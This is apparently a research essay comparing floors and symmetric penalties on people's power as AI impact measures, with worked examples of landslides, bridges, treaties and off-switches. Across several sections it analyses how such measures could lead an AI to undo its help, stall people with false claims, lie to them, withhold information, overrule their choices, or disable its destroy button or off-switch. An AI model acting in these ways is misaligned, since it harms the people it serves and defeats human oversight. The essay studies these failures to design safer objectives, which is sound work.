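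Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their planning agents. Both agents with the no-action reference put the vase back, while the agents with the other two references left it alone. Their decrease-only agent also passed, but it used the stepwise reference, so it would have passed even without the truncated difference.

### Rescuing a person and taking it back

The same incentive can apply to an AI that helps people. Suppose a landslide blocks the road out of a village. A resident who could reach eight places can now reach only two, so their power has dropped from 3 bits to 1. An AI gets a one-time reward of 50 points for clearing the road. Without the AI, the road would stay blocked, so the no-action reference stays at 1 bit.

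The table gives the total penalty in bits for three plans, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step and not yet multiplied by the penalty weight $\lambda$.

| Plan | Symmetric, no-action | Floor, no-action | Symmetric, stepwise | Floor, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the road blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear it and leave it open | 200 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear it, then block it again one step later | 2 | 0 | 3.98 | 1.98 |

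With the no-action reference, the symmetric penalty is 2 bits at every step until the AI reverses the rescue. At a weight of $\lambda=1$, the AI scores −150 points if it leaves the road open and 48 if it blocks the road again. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raises these scores to 30 and 49.8, so blocking the road again still scores higher. Above a weight of 25, the AI never clears the road. So if blocking the road again doesn't itself lose the AI any points, no positive weight leads it to clear the road and leave it open. If blocking it lost the AI 1 point, the weight would have to be below 0.005 for the AI to leave the road open.

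The floor gives the AI no reason to block the road again, whichever reference it uses. With the stepwise reference, the symmetric penalty gives it no reason to either, because clearing the road adds a penalty of 2 bits once and blocking it again adds almost 2 more.

Reversing a rescue can leave people worse off than if they had never received it. Naiff and Goel warn that undoing old changes may do severe harm because people have made decisions that depend on them. Suppose the resident could reach only their home and a workshop during the blockage. Once the road is open, they sell the workshop and take a job in town, which leaves them seven places, or about 2.8 bits. If the AI now blocks the road, they can reach only their home and have 0 bits. The symmetric penalty still falls, from 1.8 bits per step to 1, because 0 bits is closer to the reference than 2.8, while the floor penalty rises from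 0 to 1.

Even the stepwise reference does not stop an AI from planning a reversal in advance. When Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures with and without an action, they give the future steps weights that add up to 1. With these weights, opening the road for good deviates by 2 bits, but opening it for a single step deviates by only 0.02 bits. An AI under the symmetric penalty could therefore hold back the rubble with a barrier that soon collapses by itself. It would earn its 50 points, and the collapse would require no further action that the stepwise reference could count. The floor penalizes a lasting repair no more than a flimsy one.

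### Why small delays matter more to separate floors

The discounted vase result might suggest that a floor on people's power would cause offsetting too. Whether it does depends on whether the floor covers total power or each option. Suppose that traffic on the reopened road makes the resident take one step longer to reach each of the two places they already had. In Heitzig and Potham's measure with $\zeta=2$, their total power is now

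$$\log_2\bigl(6+2\times0.99^2\bigr)\approx 2.99 \text{ bits}$$

The six new places far outweigh the delay, so the total stays above its floor. With a separate floor on each of the eight places, weighted equally, the delay causes a shortfall of $2\times0.01/8=0.0025$ at every step. The AI can end this very small penalty by blocking the road, but that would take six places away from the resident to save them one step on the way to the other two.

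A designer could prevent this with a tolerance of 1 percent on each place. Ignoring delays would also work, as it did in the undiscounted vase experiment. But then a place that takes ten years to reach would count as much as the house next door. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes needs the stepwise reference.

Ignoring delays may not be enough when the measure concerns people instead of the AI. The AI in the gridworld lost nothing permanently because it could put the vase back. A resident cannot bring back a landslide, so even without a discount, a floor on every exact state of the world would count the states with a blocked road as lost. Defining options more coarsely avoids this, as with the repainted door.

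### Gains the AI can spend

As in the town with the bus service, a floor with the no-action reference lets the AI take back what it has given. After the rescue, the resident's empowerment is 2 bits above the reference, so if the AI can earn a tenth of a point by dumping quarry waste on the road, it will do so at any penalty weight. A hard floor would also permit it. Most people would not accept that rescuing a swimmer gives the rescuer a right to push the swimmer back into the water.

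An AI that plans ahead can also build up slack on purpose. If it foresees that a job will take a footbridge away from the resident and lower their power by 1 bit, it can first add 1 bit in whatever way is easiest. The job then incurs no penalty under a floor on total power. This is sometimes fair compensation, but the AI chooses what to give in exchange, and the resident may have preferred the footbridge. Setting a separate floor on each option prevents the exchange.

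With the stepwise reference, slack disappears as soon as the AI's next step begins. Dumping waste on the open road is then a 2-bit loss, which a hard floor forbids and a soft floor penalizes. The drawback, as with the never-decrease constraint, is that ending temporary help also counts as a loss. Suppose an AI can earn 5 points by lending a village a portable bridge that adds 2 bits to the resident's power. A month later, the AI will need the bridge for a job worth 50 points. The table gives the AI's score with $\lambda=10$, without discounting.

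| Plan | Floor, no-action | Floor, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bridge in the depot | 50 | 50 |
| Lend it, then take it back | 55 | 35 |
| Lend it and leave it there | 5 | 5 |

The AI lends the bridge under the no-action reference, but under the stepwise reference it keeps the bridge in the depot for a month, leaving the village without it. A hard stepwise floor has the same effect because lending the bridge would mean giving up the larger job.

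This applies only to help that the AI must act to withdraw. If it ferries people across the river, it can stop by doing nothing, which never incurs a stepwise penalty. An AI that expects to leave therefore has a reason to prefer a ferry to a bridge, even if the bridge would be more useful. A designer could reduce the problem by letting the AI lend things with a fixed end date. If the bridge folds itself up after a month, its removal is part of the original loan, and the AI doesn't need to act again. The villagers would also know not to rely on the bridge for longer than that.

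### Cleaning up after itself

Some offsetting is useful. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an AI has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so it ought to close the door behind it. The stepwise reference gives it no reason to do so. When the AI opens the door, it incurs a penalty for the broken vase, because the comparison of futures assumes that it will do nothing afterward. Closing the door later doesn't remove that penalty. Since the broken vase is by then the default outcome, the AI also incurs no further penalty for leaving the door open.

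In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gives an example with higher stakes. An AI earns a reward for driving along a straight road, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. Once the AI has accelerated, the car keeps moving if the AI does nothing. With the stepwise reference, the AI incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the AI has no reason to brake.

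Neither rule fixes this if the reference is stepwise. The symmetric penalty discourages braking, because saving the pedestrian restores options that they would lose by default. A soft floor does not penalize braking, but the AI still has a reason not to brake, since braking delays the reward. A hard floor might forbid the AI to accelerate at all. Under the no-action reference, the pedestrian crosses safely, so both rules give the AI a reason to stop.

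According to Vika, whether an AI should offset an effect depends on whether that effect is the purpose of its task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the AI should close it afterwards. Saving the vase on the conveyor belt is the purpose of the task, so the AI should not undo the rescue. The stepwise reference discourages both kinds of offsetting, while the no-action reference can encourage both.

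A floor with the no-action reference often separates useful cancelling from harmful cancelling without any information about the task. Leaving the door open deprives people of something they would otherwise have had, so the AI has a reason to close it. Opening the blocked road takes nothing from them, so the AI has no reason to block it again. The floor fails to make this distinction when the task itself is to reduce someone's options. Suppose a museum asks an AI to lock a storeroom that visitors use as a shortcut, and the AI earns its reward when the lock is in place. The visitors now have fewer routes than in the no-action scenario, so both rules give the AI a reason to unlock the door after collecting the reward.

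### Changing the task reward

Vika proposes keeping the no-action reference but changing how the AI is rewarded. Instead of a single reward for lifting the vase off the belt, the AI would get 1 point for every step that the vase is intact, so putting it back on the belt would end the reward. She argues that this is reasonable to ask of a designer, who cannot list everything the AI should leave alone but should be able to describe the finished task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* makes the same proposal, although its gridworld experiments tested for side effects and interference, not offsetting.

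In the landslide example, the AI would earn points for every step at which the road is clear. Under the symmetric penalty with $\lambda=1$, it needs more than 2 points per step to leave the road clear. If it gets 3, an open road brings it 1 point per step after the penalty. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the resident can use the road, so the AI can earn more by clearing it and putting a locked gate across it. The resident then stays at 1 bit, the penalty is zero, and the AI keeps all 3 points.

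*Low impact*, an article on the Arbital wiki, gives an older example with the same structure. An AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure. A reward for every step without cancer would not stop it, because the cure remains in place. More generally, Lindner and colleagues explain that a task has too many consequences for a designer to assign a reward to each, and those the designer leaves out do not affect the AI's reward. Under a floor, the AI has no reason to install the gate or raise the death rate, because an open road and longer lives are not losses.

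Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the proposal:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh harmful side effects. With 3 points per step for a clear road and $\lambda=1$, the AI would accept a permanent loss of almost 3 bits to a neighbor if it could find no gentler method and kept the road gated.
- Many tasks have no finished state. A bus driver earns a little for each trip and never completes the job.
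- An AI that keeps earning after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The proposal is less necessary with a floor, because a single reward is enough when the AI gains nothing by undoing its work. The proposal would still help with the storeroom, where the task causes a loss.

When a designer cannot change the task reward, Vika suggests restarting the no-action reference each time the AI earns that reward. After the AI collects its points for clearing the road, the reference becomes the resident's empowerment if the AI did nothing from then on, which is 3 bits. Blocking the road now counts as a deviation under the symmetric penalty and a loss under the floor, which no longer leaves any slack for it. When the AI is on its way to the shop, the reference does not restart until it arrives, so the AI still has a reason to close the door. The comparison at each restart must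 also include predicted futures, or the AI could collect its reward before the vase has fallen and escape the penalty.

This works only if rewards are rare. Designers often add small rewards for partial progress to speed up learning, and these would restart the reference so often that it became nearly stepwise. Each restart also builds any damage done so far into the new reference. If the AI breaks a fence while clearing the road, it has a reason to mend the fence only until it collects its reward.

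Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the AI compares a whole plan of fixed length with doing nothing for the same period, and then starts again. If the period is a day, an AI that closes the door within the day avoids the penalty for leaving it open, and blocking the road a month after clearing it brings no benefit. They note that the AI can still offset its own effects within the period and can miss harm that appears after it ends. Under the symmetric penalty, it could clear the road in the morning and block it by evening. The floor removes that incentive, although the AI could still reduce people's empowerment in the afternoon by as much as it raised it in the morning.

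Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The AI could reverse anything except the finished task and what follows from it. For example, it could close the front door but not stop the resident from using the cleared road. They call offsetting an unsolved problem and offer this approach only as a direction for research, since it requires a known graph and a task with a clear end.

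The graph also exempts too much if a task has harmful consequences. *low impact* describes an AI that must paint all cars pink and does so with self-replicating microscopic machines. The finished task leads people to notice their pink cars, but it also leads to the machines spreading across the countryside, so a rule that exempts everything downstream of the task exempts both. The article suggests that telling these consequences apart probably requires a judgment about which ones people would accept. A measure of people's power supplies part of that judgment, because machines that destroy what people depend on reduce that power, while a new coat of paint hardly affects it.

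## Does either rule lead an AI to block or undo what people choose?

An AI can also stay close to a reference level by preventing changes that people or nature would otherwise make, which researchers call interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in the sushi gridworld. After each AI move, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether it avoids the dish or knocks it off the belt by stepping into its square.

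Without any penalty, the AI mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8 out of 1. With the starting-state reference, adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty lowered the score to 0, because the AI took the dish away before the person could eat it. The truncated difference did about as badly as the absolute difference. With the no-action or stepwise reference, the AI scored close to 1 with every penalty.

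Changing the reference level therefore prevents interference, but counting only losses, as the floor does, does not. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the AI can no longer reach a state where the dish is full. That is a loss compared with the starting state, and a floor counts losses in full whoever causes them. With the other two reference levels, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison, so the AI has no loss to prevent.

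One measure, unreachability, passed even with the starting-state reference, but only because its penalty had no effect on the AI's choices. In this gridworld the AI can't get back to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

### An excuse for every morning

The experiment measured what the AI could reach. If the measure is people's power instead, taking the sushi away also removes an option from the person who wanted to eat it. An AI then has less reason to seize things, though it may still have a reason to stall.

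Suppose someone has a one-way train ticket that is valid for any of seven towns. Counting staying at home, they have eight options, or 3 bits of power. After the journey they have one option, or 0 bits. With the starting-state reference, both rules penalize the AI by 3 bits at every step after the person leaves. The AI would incur the same penalty if it tore up the ticket, because the person would then be stuck at home with 0 bits. But it could avoid almost all of the penalty by claiming every morning that the trains aren't running and suggesting that the person try again tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a day's delay lowers the person's power only to about 2.97 bits, so the AI could repeat this every day and the person would never travel.

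This trick works because the measure is calculated as if the AI will stand idle from now on. If the measure used the AI's real plans, the person would count as unable to reach any of the towns, and the shortfall would be 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham calculate power from the robot's actual policy. They expect their robot to obey orders eventually, because an order that the robot will never carry out gives nobody any power. But with this method, as with the locked door, help the robot only intends to give counts as power people already have. A designer could calculate people's power both ways and use the lower figure.

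### A new institution and a binding treaty

People can raise or lower their own power without an AI. Suppose each resident of a town has 3 bits of power when the council switches on its AI. Later, the residents decide either to open a legal advice centre, which raises everyone to 4 bits, or to sign a binding treaty with a neighbouring town, which lowers everyone to 2. The AI has no part in either decision but could block it. The table gives the penalty per resident in bits.

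| Reference level and AI's response | Centre, floor | Centre, symmetric | Treaty, floor | Treaty, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, AI lets it happen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting state, AI blocks it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No action, AI lets it happen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No action, AI blocks it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the starting-state reference, the symmetric penalty gives the AI a reason to block both decisions, while the floor gives it a reason to block only the treaty. With the no-action reference, neither rule gives it a reason to block anything, because the residents would make the same decisions without the AI. The stepwise reference produces the same figures as the no-action reference.

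The symmetric penalty does better in the last row. Suppose the treaty would close a quarry that earns the AI 5 points. Under the floor, the AI can block the treaty without penalty, because blocking it leaves the residents with more power. Under the symmetric penalty with $\lambda=10$, the AI loses 10 points if it blocks the treaty, so it leaves the treaty alone. A floor on total power therefore does not stop an AI with some other motive from blocking people's decisions to reduce their own power. Separate floors on each option do better, because having the treaty in force is one of the options the residents would lose if the AI blocked it.

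This changes if the AI influenced the decision. Suppose the residents ask it to explain the draft treaty, and they sign because the explanation reassures them. Without the AI they would not have signed, so the no-action reference stays at 3 bits and both rules count the treaty as a one-bit deviation at every step. The AI then has a reason to undermine the treaty, which is a form of offsetting. With the stepwise reference, the AI incurs the whole penalty when it gives the explanation, so it has no reason to undo the treaty later, but it does have a reason not to explain the treaty at all. Under the symmetric penalty, the same applies to good advice about opening the legal centre.

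The longer an AI operates, the larger the share of people's decisions it has influenced. Two people may meet on a bus that the AI runs, marry and move away, none of which would have happened without the bus. After ten years, the no-action reference may describe a town whose residents have different jobs, spouses and debts from the ones they actually have. An AI that holds each person to that reference could find reasons to interfere almost anywhere, so over long periods the no-action reference loses much of its advantage over the starting state.

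### People who want fewer options

Some people reduce their own options on purpose, to keep themselves from getting something they expect to want later. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of asking for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film. He would even pay extra for a room with the set disconnected.

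Schelling's earlier essay *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) opens with the passage in the *Odyssey* where Circe advises Ulysses to have his crew tie him up before he hears the Sirens. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens*, which Schelling cites, takes its title from the same story. A floor can allow this kind of self-binding if the AI looks far enough ahead. Ulysses loses his options for an hour, but without the ropes he would lose them permanently. An AI that looks only one step ahead would count only the first loss and untie him.

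The hotel guest is a harder case, because disconnecting the television doesn't give him more options later. Suppose he has two possible goals, to sleep early or to watch the film. With a working television, he would succeed in sleeping early only half the time if that were his goal, and he could certainly watch the film. In Heitzig and Potham's measure with $\zeta=2$, his power is

$$\log_2(0.5^2+1^2)\approx 0.32\text{ bits}$$

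Without the television, he can be sure of sleeping early but cannot watch the film, so his power is $\log_2 1=0$. The measure therefore counts disconnecting the television as a loss, even though it doubles his chance of doing what he wants. Disconnecting it would count as harmless only if he could never resist the film.

If an AI runs the hotel, the AI itself causes this loss when it grants the request. With the stepwise reference, both rules penalize this action, and a hard floor without a tolerance forbids it. The same is true with the no-action reference, unless a human clerk would have disconnected the set anyway.

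Gerald Dworkin asks the underlying question in the title of *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), and he rejects a simple argument that more is better. The argument, summarized in *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes from Pomona College, is that people can ignore an extra option they don't want and benefit from one they do want. It fails, for instance, for a cashier who can open the shop's safe, because robbers have a reason to threaten that cashier but not one who can't.

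Philosophers also disagree about whether choice has value apart from what people do with it. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they lead to a paradox. One condition concerns adding an option that every rational person would rank below those already available. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts such an option as much as any other.

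When an AI causes the loss, the case for a floor on people's power doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The AI may be wrong about what people want, so it should leave them able to pursue many different goals. That argument is much weaker when people give up their own options, because they usually know more about their goals than the AI does.

### When does a floor become paternalism?

A floor becomes paternalistic when it leads an AI to overrule a competent adult's informed choice to protect that person's own options. With the starting-state reference, this can happen whenever someone makes an irreversible decision, such as using a one-way ticket. With the stepwise reference, the AI may refuse to help, but it has no reason to stop people from acting without it. Refusal is milder, but it has much the same effect if nobody else can do what the person asks.

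The treaty also binds residents who voted against it and children who had no vote. Schelling raises the same problem on a smaller scale when he asks whether a majority may ban dessert in a dining room to discipline themselves. An AI that protects the minority's options is not being paternalistic, because it is protecting people from others' decisions and not overruling anyone's choice about their own life, though it may be overruling a democratic decision.

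The obvious remedy is to ignore losses that people choose, but the AI would then have to distinguish settled choices from hasty ones. People already do this for one another. Schelling notes that we expect bystanders to stop a drunk person from giving away all their money or joining the foreign legion. When someone has asked us in advance to keep them from drinking too much, we usually feel bound by that request rather than by what they say after several drinks. He also describes the film in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them not to do it, yet nobody doubts that they were right.

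But following the earlier request is not a safe general rule. Schelling's hard cases include a daughter who has trained herself to starve and whose mother disagrees with her about what counts as thin. He also admits that he is biased about people who refuse to get up in the morning, because he writes only when he is awake. He asks whether people should be able to enter a "fat farm" that may legally hold them until they reach a weight they chose on arrival. An AI running such a place would have to decide what to do if someone begged to leave.

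Asking for the same thing on several days, in different moods, is better evidence of a settled choice than asking once. That evidence is weaker when the AI may have shaped the request, since *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Giving the choice an end date limits the damage if it is a mistake.

That makes handing authority to the AI a special case. Suppose someone lets an AI choose among their eight options. If they can take the decision back the next day, the delay reduces their power by about 0.03 bits. If every option requires 30 days' notice, the loss is about 0.9 bits, and if the transfer is permanent, it is 3 bits. A floor with a tolerance of 0.1 bits would allow only the first arrangement. This limits what people may do with their own authority, but it is easier to defend than a limit on one-way tickets, because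 the AI gains the power that the person gives up.

Setting the floor at a fixed minimum would also make it less paternalistic. Some political philosophers hold that expanding choice matters only up to a level close to what well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have today. *Do we have too much choice* calls this the Sufficiency View and argues against it, saying that further increases are possible and desirable. Even if that is right, the level could still serve as a floor for people's own decisions. A person with 10 bits of empowerment could then give up several of them without the AI objecting. But a fixed minimum would be a poor limit on the AI's own actions, because it would let the AI take away everything above it.

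### Confirmation, pills and buttons

Heitzig and Potham's robot, which increases people's power without any reference level, also sometimes resists what people ask for. In one of their models, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time. The robot can require the person to repeat the order. If the repetitions don't match, the process starts again. The table gives the results for a discount factor of 0.99 per step and $\zeta=2$.

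| Orders required | Chance that the robot finally does the right thing | Person's power, including delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.88 bits |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham found that it would ask twice with the same error rate and discount factor, because that version did not count the delay in the first round of orders. In both versions, the robot considers only the person's present power. A higher error rate does not always lead to more requests, because a very error-prone person will often fail to confirm a correct order.

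The model of the coma pill also allows the robot to take the pill back. The robot's treatment of a pause button and a destroy button depends on how much the robot helps the person. Suppose the person has 100 options with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one option, while a pause removes ten for as long as it lasts. In a simulation for the 2026 paper, the robot left the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step was below about one in eleven.

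The robot is much less willing to leave the destroy button working. In the 2025 paper's example, the person has 100 options with help and a 1 percent chance per step of pressing each button. The robot disables both buttons only if the person would have about one option without help. Otherwise, it enables only the pause button. If the chance of destruction falls to 0.1 percent, the robot enables both buttons if the person would have at least about 92 options without help.

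The next table shows which of these behaviors a floor would give an AI reason to keep, assuming the AI looks many steps ahead and has a separate task.

| Behavior | Starting-state reference | No-action or stepwise reference |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for confirmation of a harmless order | No | No |
| Delaying or refusing an order that lowers power | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding a coma pill | Yes | Yes |
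| Taking away a pill the person already has | Yes | No |
| Leaving the pause button working | Usually | Usually |
| Disabling the destroy button | Yes, if the measure counts the AI's future help | No |

Under either rule, the robot no longer asks the person to confirm harmless orders. Without the robot, the person could bring about neither A nor B, and every row of the confirmation table is above that reference level. The floor therefore gives the robot no reason to require two orders instead of one. The symmetric penalty gives it a reason not to ask for a second order, since a single order leaves the person closer to the reference level.

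If someone orders the AI to erase their only archive, a hard floor forbids it to obey, however often they confirm the order, whereas a power-increasing robot would eventually obey. Under a soft floor, the AI obeys if the reward is large enough. But with the starting-state or no-action reference, it also has a reason to keep asking for confirmation, because each day of delay avoids that day's penalty.

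The pill example shows most clearly how the reference level determines whether an AI protects people from themselves. Someone who owns the pill and has 100 other options has about 6.66 bits of power. Taking the pill away reduces this by 0.014 bits, far less than the expected loss over 100 steps if they have a one in a thousand chance of taking it at each step. A floor with the starting-state reference therefore favors confiscation. The other two references already include the risk that the person will take the pill, so with them the floor gives the AI no reason to intervene. Because confiscation raises the person's expected power, the floor doesn't discourage it either, but the symmetric penalty does.

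If an AI's measure of people's power includes its future help, it has a reason to prevent its own destruction, which would lower that power below the starting state. If the measure assumes an idle AI, destruction changes very little. Under the no-action reference, people never had the AI's help, so losing it leaves them at the reference level. An AI might still disable the button that destroys it so that it can finish its task, so this button needs its own floor, just as the off-switch does.

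### Information that would change people's minds

An AI can also prevent a choice by not mentioning it. Suppose the residents are planning a sea wall and don't yet know whether they care more about the harbour or the beach. Their current plan gives them 100 points for the harbour and 40 for the beach. The AI knows of another route for the wall that would give them 99 and 95. If it tells them, they will choose the new route, because it keeps both possibilities open.

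Non-obstruction sets a strict floor for each goal, so the AI may not tell the residents about the new route. Telling them would lower the harbour score by one point, and the 55-point gain for the beach doesn't count. All three reference levels give this result if the residents would not have found the route themselves. The symmetric penalty discourages telling them even more strongly, because it counts both changes, for a total deviation of 56 points. The 98 percent tolerance discussed earlier would allow the AI to tell them here, but not if the new route gave the harbour a score of 90.

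The AI may do more than stay silent. If the residents are likely to discover the other route after the AI has started work, it has a reason to make the current plan irreversible while they still support it. At each moment, they would then do at least as well with the AI as without it for either goal, but they might later wish it hadn't made the plan irreversible.

One fix is to change the reference to what people could achieve without the AI if they knew everything it knows. Fully informed residents would choose the new route, so the reference becomes 99 for the harbour and 95 for the beach. The beach is then 55 points below the floor if the AI stays silent, but both goals meet the floor if it tells residents what it knows.

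But real people are not fully informed. If the designer assumes informed people only in the reference, the floor may be higher than real people can reach even with the AI's help, and a hard floor may then permit nothing. If the designer also assumes informed people when predicting what happens with the AI on, the floor doesn't protect people who are less informed. For example, the AI could install a flood barrier with 40 unlabelled switches, one of which floods the town, because informed residents would never touch that switch.

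A floor on total power would let the AI mention the new route, because the two scores together rise from 140 to 194. But it doesn't require the AI to be honest. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power can rise when people hold false beliefs. In their example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, each decide whether to give way. If neither does, each has a one in six chance of attaining their goal. If only one gives way, that person's chance is one in three and the other succeeds for certain. If both give way, each has a three in four chance.

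When both people have accurate beliefs, one gives way and the other doesn't. The robot can do better by its own measure if it convinces each person that the other will refuse to give way. Each then yields, expecting a one-in-three chance of success instead of one in six. Because both yield, each ends up with a three-in-four chance. If Ann would otherwise have been certain to succeed, the lie reduces her power by about 0.8 bits, which counts as a loss under a floor on each person's power. If neither would have given way without the robot, the lie leaves both above the no-action reference, so the floor permits it.

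Heitzig and Potham suggest also penalizing the difference between what people believe about one another and what the AI predicts. This would discourage this lie under either rule, but it would not make the AI mention the new route for the sea wall, because the residents are mistaken about the coast, not about one another.

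## Can the two rules be combined?

A designer can set the charge for gains anywhere between the floor's zero and the symmetric penalty's full rate. With a weight $a$ for losses and a weight $b$ for gains, the penalty for a difference $d$ from the reference is

$$f(d)=a\max(d,0)+b\max(-d,0)$$

Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ gives the floor, and $a=b=1$ gives the symmetric penalty. With $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, the AI's penalty for adding one bit to someone's power is a tenth of its penalty for removing one.

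This solves the problem of the two doors, where the AI earned 5 points for either opening or closing one and no symmetric penalty could stop the closing without also stopping the opening. The penalty is now $\lambda$ points for closing a door and $0.1\lambda$ for opening one, so any $\lambda$ between 5 and 50 stops the closing and allows the opening. More generally, a gain of $G$ bits is worth making if the task earns more than $0.1\lambda G$ points. At $\lambda=10$, the language tutor who adds 2 bits to a student's power needs a task worth more than 2 points, compared with more than 20 under the symmetric penalty.

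The small penalty also offers some protection against errors in the measure of power. Modest help is penalized only slightly, but an AI that seems to have multiplied someone's options by a million is penalized for a gain of 20 bits. An apparent gain of that size is more likely than a doubling to be a measurement error.

However, any penalty on lasting gains can still give the AI a reason to undo them. In the landslide example, the AI earns 50 points for clearing a road, which leaves a resident permanently 2 bits above the no-action reference. At $\lambda=1$, the smaller weight on gains cuts the total penalty from 200 points to 20. The AI then scores 30 if it leaves the road open, but 49.8 if it blocks the road again one step later. With the stepwise reference, the AI loses 0.2 points only once and has no reason to block the road, so unequal weights work better with that reference.

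### Harm compared with a default

Instead of charging a little for gains, a designer can reward them and charge extra for losses. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with an AI that maximizes a person's utility $U$ and subtract a charge for harm:

$$V=U-\lambda h$$

The harm $h$ is how much worse off the person is than if the AI had taken some default action, such as giving a placebo, or zero if they are no worse off. Since $U$ already includes every gain and loss once, the AI weighs benefits at 1 and harms at $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, it causes harm only if the benefit is more than twice as large.

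The harm penalty resembles a soft floor, but it compares outcomes case by case before averaging them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both raise the survival rate from 50 to 80 percent, so a floor on the average chance of survival penalizes neither. But half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.1, while the harm of treatment 1 is zero. At $\lambda=1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

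In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 for a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An AI that maximizes the average return multiplies by 20, which turns a possible $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An AI that also subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because it does not distinguish the risks it adds from those Alice already had.

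The same choice shows how penalizing gains narrows the range of useful penalty weights. In the next table, the task reward is the average return, the penalty is in dollars, and the reference is Alice's untouched investment.

| Charge on gains | AI multiplies the investment by 20 | AI makes the safe trade | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | $\lambda$ below about 12 | $\lambda$ above about 12 | never |
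| $b=0.1$ | $\lambda$ below 5.2 | $\lambda$ from 5.2 to 10 | $\lambda$ above 10 |
| $b=1$ | $\lambda$ below 0.86 | $\lambda$ from 0.86 to 1 | $\lambda$ above 1 |

The first row is the harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues. A designer who uses it can err on the side of caution without losing the safe trade. With $b=0.1$, the designer has to choose a weight within a factor-of-two range, and with the symmetric penalty that range is much narrower.

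The main weakness of the harm-averse objective is how much the AI must know. The AI needs the person's utility function, a requirement that Heitzig and Potham's measure of power was meant to avoid. It also needs a causal model, because outcome statistics alone cannot show which of the patients who died would have lived without treatment.

### A floor for people and a limit for the AI

A designer who worries about AI systems accumulating power can penalize that directly and leave people's gains alone. If $P$ is people's power and $A$ is the AI's own, the AI maximizes

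$$\text{task reward}-\lambda_P\max(P_{\text{ref}}-P,\,0)-\lambda_A\,|A-A_{\text{ref}}|$$

Take the robot that opens a box of ten switches, only four of which have labels people can read. Suppose opening the box earns 5 points, each switch gives whoever controls it 1 bit, and all the penalty weights are 1.

| What the robot does | Floor on people's power | Symmetric penalty on people's power | Floor plus limit on the AI |
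|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all ten switches | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Hands over four, keeps six | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Hands over four, disables six | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Only the combination favors handing over what people can use and disabling the rest. It also discourages the AI from disabling its off-switch, as in the early gridworld experiments.

This combination works less well when the AI and a person gain power together. If the robot unlocks the door to the far room, it can go in too, so it is penalized for its own gain in power. With the no-action reference, the penalty applies at every step, which gives the robot a reason to lock the door again once it has the parcel. The person would lose half their rooms, but the floor would allow this because they would only be back at the reference level. Using the stepwise reference for the AI's own power removes this reason, although the robot is still penalized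 once for opening the door.

A symmetric limit also discourages the AI from giving up power. A robot that hands its only key to a person is penalized for losing access to a room. With the starting-state reference, an AI would even have a reason to resist being switched off, since that takes away all its power. A ceiling, which counts only gains in the AI's power, avoids both problems. With either limit, the designer has to count the power of any helper the AI builds as the AI's own.

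### Putting safety strictly before the task

All these penalties can lose out to a large enough task reward. In Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, safety has strict priority instead. The AI gives each course of action five scores, in this order of importance:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
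2. Access to the off-switch: zero at best, and lower the more the AI expects its move to change whether the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: zero at best, −1 at worst.
5. The task, with a score that has fixed limits.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh a safety score. Suppose task scores run from −1 to 1 and the designer wants to rule out any impact of 0.1 or more. The task can change the sum by at most 2 points, so the penalty for an impact of 0.1 must exceed 2, which requires a weight above 20. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions.

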